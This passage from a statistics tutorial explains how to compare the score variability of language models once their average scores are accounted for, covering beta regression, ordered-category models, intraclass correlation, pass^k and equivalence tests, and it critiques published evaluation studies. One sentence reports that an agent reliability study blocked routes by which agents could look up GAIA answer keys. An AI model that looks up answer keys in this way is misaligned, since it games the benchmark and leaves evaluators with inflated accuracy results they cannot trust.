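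To estimate γ2, the evaluator needs many prompts with different means, so that the data show how each model's SD changes with its mean. Prompts with means near the middle of the scale provide little of this information. On a 0–10 scale, the largest possible SD is 4.0 at a mean of 2 and 5.0 at a mean of 5, so even with γ2 = 1 the SD would rise by only 25% between those two means.

Suppose an evaluator runs both models five times on each of 50 prompts, with means spread evenly from 1 to 5. If the scores were normal and the prompts affected the spread only through the mean, the standard error of γ2 would be about 0.26. A 95% interval would extend about 0.5 to either side, so it could easily run from 0.5 to 1.5. For two models whose means differ as much as A's and B's, an error of 0.26 in γ2 shifts γ1 by 0.11, more than the adjusted difference of 0.09.

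The ranges of the two models' means must also overlap. If A's means were all below 2 and B's all above 4, the regression could still produce a value for γ1, but only by extending each model's curve into a range where that model has no scores, so a bend in the curve there would go undetected.

Partial overlap between the choice of model and the mean term in the spread equation makes the estimate of γ1 less precise. Mestdagh and colleagues give the example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.82, which multiplies the variance of their coefficients by 3. If the choice of model and the mean term were that strongly correlated, the interval for γ1 would be about 1.75 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

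An evaluator can create overlap between the models' means by choosing suitable prompts. If B is generally more harmful, the set should include provocative requests that raise A's mean and mild ones that lower B's. A small pilot can identify these prompts. The comparison should use fresh runs, because some prompts will have had unusual means in the pilot by chance, and their means will tend to move back towards the average.

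If there are too few prompts or too little overlap, the evaluator can set γ2 to 1 and state that this is an assumption. The analysis then compares relative SDs, with random effects for prompts.

### What happens when an equation is wrong

The evaluator will never know the correct equations exactly. Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025), in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, simulated data from known equations and tested what happened when a regression left something out. Their data imitated patients with a liver disease. By default, each data set had 200 patients with an average of 15 measurements each, and they repeated each simulation 500 times. Age affected both the mean and the spread, and each patient also had their own average level and variability.

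In the simulations, the two equations did not affect each other equally. When the equation for the spread was wrong, the estimated effect of age on the mean was still centred on the true value, though less precise. The estimate's SD was 0.011 with the correct equations, 0.018 when the spread equation left out age, and 0.044 when it left out both age and the patients' own levels of variability. In the last case, the average standard error was only 0.028, so the intervals were too narrow.

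Leaving age out of the equation for the mean biased the estimated effects on the spread, even though the equation for the spread was correct. Any effect the mean equation leaves out remains in the residuals and becomes part of the estimated spread.

| Left out of the regression | SD of the estimated effect of age on the spread | Average standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Age, from the equation for the mean | 0.017 | 0.017 |
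| Patients' own levels of variability | 0.032 | 0.014 |

The middle row is the most worrying. The estimates were biased, but they varied no more than the correct ones and had the same standard error, so a researcher would have seen no sign of the problem in the output.

In language model evaluations, the model × prompt effect is the easiest term to leave out of the mean equation. Suppose omitting it adds 1.0 to each model's apparent variance. SDs of 1.2 and 2.0 would then appear as 1.56 and 2.24, and their ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.43. The evaluator would understate the difference in spread because both SDs would include, as noise, real differences in which prompts are hard for each model.

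The bottom row is from a fit that leaves out the prompt effect on the spread. The standard error there was less than half the actual SD of the estimates, so many apparently significant results would be false.

In a separate simulation, the effect of age on the spread differed from patient to patient. A regression that ignored this had an average standard error of 0.017, about half the actual SD of its estimates (0.033). With language models, γ1 could similarly differ between prompts, for example if B is more erratic than A on copyright requests but not on requests about weapons. This is quite likely in a varied test, so the evaluator should add a model × prompt effect to the spread equation too.

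When Jeanselme and colleagues added irrelevant predictors to both equations, the estimates were as good as those from the correct equations, but fitting took over 50% longer.

The simulations used normally distributed outcomes with no floor or ceiling, and the equation for the spread did not include the mean. They therefore can't show how much error a wrong mean–spread curve causes. On a bounded scale, a poor equation for the mean could affect the estimated spread through both the leftover variation and the γ2 term.

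### Beta regression with a precision equation

Normally distributed errors don't suit harm scores that crowd against the floor, because they would put some of the scores below it. Beta regression replaces the normal distribution with the beta, which stays between the two ends. Its second parameter is the precision φ, which is the same quantity as v in earlier sections. Since the variance is the largest possible variance divided by 1 + φ,

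log SD = ½log[(mean − L)(U − mean)] − ½log(1 + φ).

This is the earlier spread equation with γ2 fixed at 1, so beta regression always makes the same adjustment as the relative SD. Because it assumes how the spread depends on the mean instead of estimating it, it doesn't need prompts with a wide range of means, but its adjustment will be wrong if the real relationship is different.

Many beta regressions have a single precision for all the data. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate charts, uses one of these. Such a regression can compare averages, but it assumes that the models' spreads are equal once the mean is accounted for. To test that assumption, the evaluator adds an equation for the precision:

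log φ = δ0 + δ1·model.

Here δ0 and δ1 are coefficients, unrelated to the normalised variance δ. As *A Percentile-Focused Regression Method for Applied Data with Irregular Error Structures* (2026) notes, a negative coefficient in this equation means more spread, because higher precision means tighter clustering.

With precisions of 5.25 for A and 4.25 for B, δ1 is log(4.25/5.25), or −0.21, so B's precision is 19% lower than A's. At the same mean, B's SD is √(6.25/5.25), or 1.09, times A's, the same ratio as with the relative SD. An evaluator should convert the result to a ratio of SDs before reporting it, since "19% less precise" sounds like a bigger difference than "9% more spread out".

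The beta distribution doesn't allow scores exactly at the floor or ceiling, but judges often give them. One solution is to treat each score as an interval, so that a 0 stands for anything below 0.5. Another is to model the probability of a score at either end separately and use the beta distribution only for the scores in between. The precision then describes only those middle scores. A model that alternates between 0 and 5 could have a very high precision, because its middle scores are all 5.

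Location-scale models of repeated judge scores are hard to find in the literature on language models. The closest example is *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026), which compared three base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. Each of the six models answered 100 prompts in each of four tasks, 100 times per prompt. The paper gave each set of 100 answers a diversity score between 0 and 1, based on how much the answers differed in meaning, for a total of 2,400 scores.

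They analysed these scores with a beta regression whose precision equation included the task, the model family, whether the model was instruction-tuned, the length of the answers and a measure of randomness per token. The coefficient for instruction tuning was 1.315 (standard error 0.255). With everything else in the equation equal, the precision of the diversity scores was about 3.7 times as high for the tuned models (95% interval about 2.3 to 6.1). This roughly halves the SD if the precision is well above 1.

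Each diversity score already measures variation among repeated answers, so the precision describes how much that variation differs from prompt to prompt. The precision result therefore doesn't show that instruction-tuned models answer more consistently. The equation for the mean does address consistency, and its coefficient for instruction tuning was −0.325, which indicates less diverse answers at an average level of randomness per token and the same length. But that gap depends on the randomness, because diversity rose about three times as steeply with it in the tuned models.

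Cheng and colleagues also had only one diversity score per model and prompt, so their precision combines chance variation with lasting differences in how each model responds to particular prompts. Repeated judge scores would let an evaluator separate the two.

### Ordered categories with a scale for each model

A judge's scores are often ordered labels, such as harmless, borderline and harmful, rather than measurements. The step from 0 to 1 on a harm scale may be smaller than the step from 7 to 8. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that treating such scores as equally spaced numbers can reverse the apparent direction of effects, and that collecting more data can't correct this.

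An ordered-category model assumes that each answer has an underlying harmfulness on a scale without ends. The judge divides this scale at a series of cut-points and reports the category in which the answer falls. The probability of a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = σ[(location − cut-point k)/s],

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The location is the typical harmfulness of a model's answers to that prompt, and s is the scale, which measures how widely they vary. The underlying quantity has no natural unit, so the evaluator sets s to 1 for A and estimates it for B. The logarithm of B's scale takes the place of γ1. No γ2 term is necessary, because the underlying scale has no floor or ceiling to compress the spread.

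Suppose a judge sorts two new models' answers to one prompt into low, medium and high harm.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 30% | 50% |
| High | 5% | 20% |
| Log odds of medium or high | −0.85 | 0.00 |
| Log odds of high | −2.94 | −1.39 |
| Distance between the cut-points | 2.10 | 1.39 |

The log odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], the inverse of the logistic function. The two cut-points are 2.10 units apart for the first model and 1.39 for the second. The judge used the same cut-points for both, so the second model's unit must be 2.10/1.39, or 1.51, times as large. The second model's answers therefore vary about 50% more in underlying harmfulness than the first's.

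Unlike the location-scale regression with an unknown γ2, this method gives an adjusted difference from a single prompt, but only because it assumes a shape for the underlying distribution. With a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the ratio would be 1.33. If the evaluator coded the categories as 0, 1 and 2, the ratio of the relative SDs would be 1.09. With only three categories, both curves fit the percentages perfectly, so the evaluator can't use the data to choose between them. With more categories or more prompts, the evaluator could check the fit.

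The method also requires the judge to apply the same cut-points to both models. If the judge gave the top label less readily to one model's answers, perhaps because of their polite style, that model would appear less variable. Pass/fail scores have only one cut-point, so a change in its distance from the location can offset any change in s.

Researchers who study language-model judges with ordered-category models usually use the scale to describe the judge. *AGORA* (2026) gives each judge a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives one to each wording of a judge's instructions and interprets its inverse as the amount of noise. *Accounting for Bias* recommends a model that adjusts for each judge's strictness but has no separate scales for the judges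 or the models they score. To compare the variability of the models that wrote the answers, an evaluator has to give each of those models its own scale.

### Fitting and checking

1. Plot each model's SD against its mean for every prompt. If the two models' means barely overlap, collect scores on more prompts before going further.
2. Choose beta regression for fine-grained scores and an ordered-category model for scales with only a few levels.
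3. Include prompt effects and model × prompt effects in the equations for both the mean and the spread.
4. Simulate about 1,000 data sets from the fitted regression, with the same numbers of prompts and runs as the real one. For each model, compare the simulated and actual shares of scores at the floor and at the ceiling. Also compare the SDs on prompts with low, middling and high means.
5. Set the difference in spread to zero, simulate again and refit the regression to each data set. If the test works, about 5% of these data sets will show a significant difference.
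6. Refit the regression to the real scores with another mean–spread curve.

The comparison at the floor can show that a distribution is a poor choice even when the mean and SD fit perfectly. If A's scores followed a beta distribution and the judge rounded to whole numbers, about 48% of them would be 0. A judge who gave 0 in only 30% of the 200 runs, and 1 in most of the others, could produce nearly the same mean and SD. Chance would move the share of 0s by only about 3.5 percentage points, so the evaluator should reject the beta distribution in that case. Cheng and colleagues did a similar check, comparing their residuals with simulated ones, and found no significant problem with the shape of the distribution (p = 0.47), the overall spread (p = 0.11) or the number of outliers (p = 0.084).

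Standard software can fit most of these models. Jeanselme and colleagues fitted their regressions with brms, a package for the R programming language. *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (2026) describes another package, in which the user writes a separate formula for the spread that can include random effects. Estimating γ2 takes more work because the equation for the spread has to use the fitted mean. The evaluator can write such a regression directly in Stan, a language for statistical models.

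For the last step, the evaluator can compare γ2 = 1 with an estimated γ2, or replace the formula with a flexible curve. *Scalable and robust regression models for continuous proportional data* (2025) offers two alternatives to beta regression, cobin and micobin, each with its own variance formula. The choice of distribution can matter a great deal near the floor, where switching from the beta to the logit-normal reversed the order of A and B.

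## Pass/fail scores: what can differ once the average is fixed

The pass rate p on a single prompt fixes the variance at p(1 − p). If two models pass a prompt equally often, they have the same spread on it, and no regression or larger sample can find a difference. If an evaluator counted every harm score below 8 as a pass, the invented models A and B could no longer differ in spread at the same mean.

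On a test with many prompts, two models with the same average pass rate can still differ in how their pass rates vary from prompt to prompt, and this variation determines how consistently they behave.

### The same average with opposite consistency

Suppose model C passes each prompt half the time, while model D always passes half of the prompts and always fails the rest. Both have an average pass rate of 50%.

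If p is the pass rate on each prompt, the law of total variance described earlier becomes

average p × (1 − average p) = average within-prompt variance + between-prompt variance.

The left side depends only on the average pass rate, so the two parts add up to the same total for any two models with the same average.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
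| Within-prompt variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.25 |

With one run per prompt, C and D look the same, since each passes about half of the test. A second run distinguishes them, because C's two results differ on about half of the prompts while D's never differ. In general, two runs on a prompt with pass probability p give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of prompts with different results estimates the within-prompt variance.

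If an evaluator reruns the same 100 prompts, C's score has an SD of 5 percentage points and D's score doesn't change. If the evaluator draws 100 new prompts each time, both scores have an SD of 5 points. An evaluator who reports only the standard error for new prompts would therefore miss the difference between the models.

Which model is better depends on whether the answers are checked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* has a similar example with two agents at 60% accuracy, and favors the one that succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, because developers can find out what it fails at and users can avoid those tasks. That is right when nobody checks the answers. If a program can check them, C is more useful, because a few retries will solve almost any task, whereas retrying never helps D.

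### A consistency metric and its correction

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most prominent attempt to measure consistency separately from accuracy. The published version covers 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The researchers used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it, and acknowledge that using temperature 0 may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature.

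They calculated twelve metrics. One of them, outcome consistency, is about whether an agent passes or fails the same task every time. In the preprint of February 2026, its value for each task was

1 − (sample variance of the runs) / [p̂(1 − p̂)],

where p̂ is the share of runs that passed. The idea was to remove the influence of accuracy by dividing by the largest variance possible at that pass rate.

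For pass/fail scores, however, the variance always equals that maximum. Suppose an agent passes three of five runs. Its p̂ is 0.6, so p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.24. The sample variance is 0.30, because it divides by four instead of five. The ratio is therefore 1.25, and it is the same for one, two or four passes. One minus 1.25 is negative, and the software clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1, according to Princeton's *Methodology* page. So every task with mixed results scored 0, and every task with five identical results scored 1. The average over tasks was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

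That share separates C from D, but it also depends on accuracy. If an agent passes a task with probability 0.5, all five runs agree 6% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, they agree 59% of the time. An agent that became more accurate on every task would therefore usually appear more consistent too.

Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final version. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the new score for each task as (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 1 when every run has the same result, 0.36 when one or four runs in five pass, and 0.04 when two or three do.

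The explanation on the tracker attributes the problem to the sample variance, which is larger than the variance of the observed runs by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. But using the variance of the observed runs would not have fixed it. That variance is exactly p̂(1 − p̂), so dividing it by p̂(1 − p̂) gives 1, and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The corrected score, 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25, works because it instead divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any pass rate. The correction makes the score smooth by dropping the adjustment for accuracy, which was the purpose of the original formula.

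As a result, an agent's average accuracy still sets a minimum for its outcome consistency. If the average pass rate is 90%, outcome consistency can't be below 0.64, while at 50% it can be as low as 0. The table shows the scores that three invented models would get on average with five runs per task.

| Model | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 50% of the time (C) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
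| Passes every task 90% of the time | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Always passes half of the tasks, always fails the rest (D) | 1 | 1 |

C scores 0.20 instead of 0 because five runs often split less evenly between passes and fails than the true pass rate implies. Princeton used the variance of the observed runs, reasoning that the metric should describe those runs. The sample variance with the new denominator is the better choice for predicting future runs. It gives some tasks a slightly negative score, but the average is correct, and C's average would be 0.

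The mistake has little effect on the main conclusion that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, which makes up a third of overall reliability. For the same runs, the correction can raise a task's outcome consistency by at most 0.36, and so an agent's overall reliability by at most 0.04. The rest of the reliability score depends on how closely an agent repeats its actions and costs, how well its stated confidence predicts success, and how well it handles faults and rephrased instructions.

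After adding newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers again found clear gains in accuracy and only small gains in reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors. The final version also blocks three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, such as from online copies of the answer key. An agent that looks up the answers would seem more accurate and more consistent than it is.

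Princeton reports that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. For outcome consistency, the reason may simply be that a weak model fails the same tasks every time. On the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent with 79.1% accuracy. The lowest outcome consistency is 0.55, for an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

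The same effect may explain a result in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that surprised the researchers. They expected consistency to be lowest on GAIA tasks of medium difficulty, but it rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others. A strong model whose pass rate drops from 90% to 50% on harder tasks would become less consistent, while a weak one whose pass rate drops from 50% to 10% would become more consistent. A review of the preprint on PREreview asked whether the twelve metrics are correlated with one another, but for outcome consistency, the correlation with accuracy is at least as important.

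### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) does adjust for the average pass rate. It is the between-prompt variance divided by the total variance:

ICC = between-prompt variance / [average p × (1 − average p)].

C has an ICC of 0 and D has an ICC of 1. The model that passes every task 90% of the time also has an ICC of 0, although its corrected consistency score is 0.71. The ICC is also the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, so it measures how much knowing one result helps predict the next, beyond knowing the average.

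One minus the ICC is the within-prompt variance divided by the largest value that variance could have at the same average score. It makes the same kind of adjustment as the normalised variance δ, but for the whole test rather than a single prompt.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts five times each. The model passes 40 of them every time, passes another 30 three times out of five, and fails the remaining 30 every time.

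1. The average pass rate is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.58.
2. The sample variance is 0.30 on each of the 30 mixed prompts and 0 on the others, so the average within-prompt variance is 0.09.
3. The observed pass rates have a variance of 0.172. Chance in the five runs contributes 0.09/5 = 0.018 of this, so the between-prompt variance is 0.154.
4. The ICC is 0.154/(0.154 + 0.09), or 0.63.

To compare two models, the evaluator should run both on the same prompts and bootstrap the difference between their ICCs by resampling whole prompts, as with graded scores.

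The tracker's figures allow a rough estimate of its agents' ICC. The calculation assumes that accuracy and consistency are averaged over the same tasks with the same weights, and it corrects for having five runs.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Estimated ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The agents with 79.1% and 52.8% accuracy differ in outcome consistency but have about the same ICC, so accuracy can explain that gap. The least accurate agent drops from nearly the top of this table to third. But the two agents with accuracies close to 50% still differ a good deal, and accuracy can't explain that difference.

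The ICC also has a weakness, because it depends on the prompts. If all the prompts are about equally hard for a model, their pass rates will be similar and the ICC will be low. Two models can also have different ICCs just because one is stronger. For example, a model with pass rates of 12%, 50% and 88% on three prompts has an ICC of 0.39. If a better model has the same pattern shifted up by 2 in log odds, its pass rates are 50%, 88% and 98%, and its ICC is 0.26. On the log-odds scale, only the average has changed. As with graded scores, the evaluator has to say which adjustment they made.

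### When pass counts vary more than chance allows

The beta-binomial model describes the same variation as a distribution of pass counts. It assumes that the pass rates of different prompts follow a beta distribution, and that the runs of each prompt are then independent. If p is the average pass rate and ρ the ICC, the number of passes in K runs of a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of

Kp(1 − p)[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

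The term before the square bracket is the variance for independent trials with a single pass rate. The bracket adjusts it for the correlation between every pair of runs. With five runs and an average of 50%, the variance is 1.25 when ρ is 0 and 3.75 when ρ is 0.5. For D it is 6.25, because every count is either 0 or 5. Overdispersion is any excess over the variance for independent trials.

An evaluator who ignores overdispersion will be too confident about averages. Suppose a test has 50 prompts with ten runs each, an average pass rate of 50% and an ICC of 0.6. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. For generalising to similar prompts, the variance of the average is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.6 = 6.4 times as large, so the correct standard error is 5.7 points.

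Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found overdispersion in results from AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. They started from a Rasch model, in which the log odds of a pass equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. A beta-binomial distribution fitted both sets of results much better than the binomial. The ranking of agents hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters when two agents have similar scores.

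The Rasch model already allows tasks to differ in difficulty, so the extra variation must have another source. An agent may be better at some tasks than its overall ability predicts. Its pass rates would then differ from the predicted ones, but its runs would still be independent. Alternatively, the runs may not be independent, for example because the service behaves differently from day to day. Buran and Čadek use a single overdispersion parameter for all agents, so their analysis isn't designed to show whether one agent is more erratic than another, which would require a separate parameter for each agent.

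Pass/fail results on a single prompt can vary more than the pass rate implies only if the runs are dependent. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 runs on Monday and 8 of 20 on Tuesday. The variance of all 40 scores is 0.65 × 0.35, because the pass rate fixes it. But two groups of 20 independent runs with the same pass rate would differ this much only about 0.2% of the time, so something probably changed overnight. An evaluator can notice this only by recording when each run happened.

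### Questions that a model always passes or always fails

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) includes a clear example of two models with fairly similar averages but very different consistency. The study used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question ten times at temperature 0.7. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

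| Model | Average accuracy | ICC | Chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.0% | 0.780 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.6% | 0.735 | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.9% | 0.894 | 5% |
| Qwen 3 | 47.7% | 0.958 | 2% |

Qwen 3's within-prompt variance was only about a sixth of Llama 3.1's. The averages can't explain this difference, because Qwen 3's is closer to 50%, which leaves slightly more room for its runs to differ. The result holds for small models at one temperature, and Qwen 3 ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

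Most questions were at one end of the scale. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 953 and 763. (Ten passes out of ten don't prove a pass rate of 100%, since a model with a true rate of 90% would manage it about a third of the time.)

Cacioli wanted to know which questions had changed between versions, so the analysis left out questions on which both versions were at the floor or ceiling. This removed 52.4% of questions for the Llama pair and 67.4% for the Qwen pair. The exclusion is reasonable for detecting change, but it would be a mistake when comparing consistency, because a model is most consistent on the questions it always passes or always fails. Qwen has more of these questions, so dropping them would hide much of its advantage.

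The rest of the study shows what an average can conceal. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but this was the balance of 306 questions that improved and 254 that got worse. (The paper gives two different totals for the Llama pair, 426 and 591 changed questions, so its Llama counts are less useful.)

To decide whether a question had changed, Cacioli divided the change in its pass rate by a single standard error for all questions. With ten runs per version, this flags any question that gained or lost at least two passes. But pass/fail scores vary most near a pass rate of 50%, where two versions with the same true pass rate would differ by two or more passes about half of the time. The method therefore flags too many questions in the middle of the range. Cacioli calls it a simple approximation and says a beta-binomial model would handle the unequal variances. Most of the changes in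 Qwen are still too big to be noise. Half of the flagged questions moved by at least nine passes out of ten.

### Passing every time

Many users need an agent to succeed every time. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") measures this as the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The better-known pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| | C | D |
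|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% |

Princeton found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it tested, so each model has tasks that it passes on some attempts and fails on others.

Raising the observed pass rate to the power k overestimates pass^k. Suppose an agent passes three of five runs. Squaring 0.6 gives 0.36, but only three of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two passes, so the correct estimate of pass^2 is 0.30. Counting groups of k runs this way requires at least k runs per task. To estimate pass^100 from five runs, the evaluator would have to assume a distribution for the pass rates, and the estimate would depend heavily on it.

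Like the other raw measures, pass^k rises with accuracy. If the average pass rate is p, pass^k lies between p^k, when every task has the same pass rate, and p, when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others. At 90% accuracy, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. Where an agent falls within that range reflects its consistency. For k = 2, the position in the range is exactly the ICC:

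ICC = (pass^2 − p²) / (p − p²).

### Failing at least once

Safety tests often check whether a prompt will ever produce a harmful answer. Suppose a model fails in 1% of answers on average, and users send each prompt 100 times. If every prompt has the same 1% risk, the chance that a prompt never fails is 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of prompts fail at least once. If 1% of prompts fail every time and the others never do, only 1% of prompts fail at least once. The beta-binomial model gives the values in between.

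| ICC | Prompts that fail at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1% |

The expected number of harmful answers is one per 100 in every row. If each harmful answer does the same damage, the ICC doesn't change the expected total. The ICC does matter when someone wants help with one particular request and can keep trying. If the risk is spread evenly across requests, that person will usually succeed within a few hundred attempts, whatever the request. If the risk is concentrated, most requests never work, but a few work right away, and developers can fix those few if they find them.

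Angell and colleagues' results, described in the first section, suggest that risk varies widely from request to request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests when each was tried 10,000 times. If every request had carried the same risk, that would imply a rate of about 1.3 harmful answers per 10,000. But when Llama answered each request once at temperature 0, 1.6% of the answers were harmful, which is more than 100 times that rate. The difference in temperature is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

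*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* adapts a method that factories use on electronics, which applies heat and vibration to make faults appear sooner. For language models, it uses higher sampling temperatures and small changes to the prompt instead. A preliminary phase used one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, to determine how many repeats the test needed. The main comparison used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark. Each model answered them three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark, and then many more times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the three-run test sometimes had substantially different failure rates on the longer one.

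The study counts an answer as a failure whenever its judge doesn't label it safe and coherent, so these failure rates include gibberish as well as harmful answers. Higher temperatures tend to produce more gibberish, so a model's failure rate could rise with temperature even if it gave no more harmful answers. An evaluator who wants to predict harm should count harmful answers separately.

The study also treats repeated answers as independent trials with a fixed failure probability for each model, prompt and temperature. According to the study, shared servers and rate limits could make answers correlated, which would make its margins of uncertainty too narrow. Predicting how many prompts in a risk category will ever fail also requires the failure rate of each prompt, not just the average. As the table shows, an average of 1% is compatible with anything from 1% to 63% of prompts failing at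 least once in 100 attempts.

Repeating prompts also can't make up for having too few of them. If a model fails only on one prompt in 100, a test with 90 randomly chosen prompts will include none of the failing ones about 40% of the time, however often each prompt is repeated. If the model instead has a 1% chance of failing on each run of any prompt, running each of the 90 prompts ten times will almost certainly produce a failure.

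## Deciding whether the difference survived

Comparing two models' spreads before and after adjusting for the mean gives two estimates, each with its own interval. In the table below, "found" means that the 95% interval excludes equal spread.

| Raw difference | Adjusted difference | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | One model varies more, and its mean does not fully explain why |
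| Found | Not found | One model varies more, and its mean may be the whole reason |
| Not found | Found | One model varies more than expected at its mean |
| Not found | Not found | The data do not settle whether the spreads differ |

The invented models A and B belong in the second row. B's raw SD is clearly larger, at 1.67 times A's. Its relative SD is 1.09 times A's, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.26.

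The pattern in the third row can occur in practice. Suppose two models both have an SD of 1.5 on the 0–10 harm scale, one with a mean of 1.0 and the other with a mean of 3.0. Their relative SDs are 0.50 and 0.33, so the less harmful model varies about 50% more than the other once the floor is taken into account. If its mean rose to 3.0 and its relative SD stayed the same, its SD would rise to 2.3, compared with 1.5 for the other model.

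Occasionally both differences are found but point in opposite directions. The evaluator should then report both, because neither one cancels the other.

A difference can also stop being statistically significant even if its size barely changes. Suppose the raw SD ratio is 1.30, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.54, and a regression that includes the mean gives 1.28, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.72. The second interval includes 1 because the adjusted estimate is less precise, not because it is much smaller, so the evaluator has no reason to attribute the difference to the mean.

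### A check by hand

A reader with only the means and SDs can estimate how much of a gap in SD the means explain by calculating what B's SD would be if B had the same normalised variance as A.

1. A's normalised variance is 1.44/9 = 0.16.
2. The largest possible variance at B's mean is 3 × 7 = 21.
3. With A's normalised variance, B's variance would be 0.16 × 21 = 3.36, and its SD would be 1.83.

B's observed SD is 2.0, which is 0.80 higher than A's. The difference in means accounts for 1.83 − 1.20 = 0.63 of that gap, or about 79%.

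The percentage depends a little on where the calculation starts. If A had B's normalised variance, A's SD would be 1.31, and the means would account for 0.69, or 86% of the gap. Using logarithms gives 83% from either direction. The method justifies only a rough figure of about four-fifths, and that is the central estimate. If the adjusted ratio were 0.94, the lower end of its interval, the means would explain more than the whole gap.

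### Testing whether two spreads are close enough

The interval from 0.94 to 1.26 is consistent with equal relative SDs, but also with a relative SD 20% larger for B. Mara and Cribbie (2017), in *Equivalence of Population Variances*, explain why ordinary tests such as Levene's cannot show that two variances are equal. These tests assume equality until the data contradict it, and as the sample grows, they become more likely to reject equality because of a difference too small to matter.

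An equivalence test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and tries to rule out differences at least that large. The standard method, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), tests against each end of the margin separately. Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the margin.

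For A and B, the 90% interval for the ratio of relative SDs is about 0.96 to 1.23. The models fail the test with a margin of 20% (ratios from 0.83 to 1.20) and pass with a margin of 25% (0.80 to 1.25). An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could get either result, so the margin has to be fixed beforehand.

There is no standard margin. Mara and Cribbie cite a rough guide from the statistician Stefan Wellek, in which differences of up to 10% are very small and differences above 20% matter in practice, but they and Wellek advise choosing a margin for each study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared the average scores of eight models near the top of a scale and used a margin of 5 percentage points because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points away. To set a margin for spread, an evaluator could work out how much larger the SD would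 have to be before very harmful answers became common enough to change a deployment decision.

It must also be clear whether the margin applies to variances or SDs. In some of its simulations, *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data* (2020) treats variances as equivalent if their ratio is between 0.5 and 2. That seems generous, since it allows one SD to be up to 41% larger than the other. A and B would easily pass after adjustment.

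If nobody fixed a margin in advance, the evaluator can report the smallest margin that the models would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different measure. For A and B it is about 23%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as bounds on the size of a difference, not as declarations of equivalence. In one of its comparisons the estimate was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but the smallest passing margin was 0.43, so it classes the result as inconclusive. (There are also tests designed for margins chosen after the fact. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops some for averages.)

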